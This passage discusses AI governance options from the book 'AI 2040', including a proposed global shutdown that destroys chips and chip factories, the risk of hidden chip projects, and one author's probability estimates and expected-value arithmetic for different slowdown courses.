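*AI 2040* includes a complete shutdown, Plan S, as an alternative but doesn't recommend it, mainly because its authors expect it to break down eventually. But the AI Futures Project told one reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

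Another reader proposed making a shutdown last by having governments destroy many of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and disperse the teams who know how to build them. This would deal directly with the problem of accumulated chips. If the agreement then failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would leave time to negotiate another.

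One author replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would matter more under it. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little if everyone else had billions, but if everyone else had almost none, it could spend a decade improving its algorithms and then be far ahead. The reader thought spies would probably find such a project, and that countries serious enough to destroy their own factories would then bomb it. The project's chips would also wear out, perhaps within about five years, so it would need a secret supply of new ones to continue.

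### The authors' odds

One of the six authors published personal estimates of the chance of "a great future":

| Course | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of a crude slowdown, using harsh compute caps that don't exempt safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are one person's judgements, and no experiment or historical record could confirm them. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. The two may not disagree by much, because the 95% figure is conditional on the plan going well for ten years.

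That assumption matters because a slowdown is estimated to have an even chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first decade. If half of all attempts fail, and a failed attempt leaves the same 20% chance of a great future as no slowdown, Plan A would give a 58% chance and the crude slowdown 35%. If the accumulated chips meant that a failed Plan A left only a 5% chance, Plan A's overall chance would fall to 50%.

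Both courses still look far better than a 20% chance of a great future without a slowdown, but many critics reject that 20% estimate. If someone puts the chance at 90% instead, and failure does no extra harm, the same calculation gives 92.5% for Plan A. If the accumulated chips lowered the chance after a failure from 90% to 80%, Plan A would come out at 87.5%, below the 90% without a slowdown.
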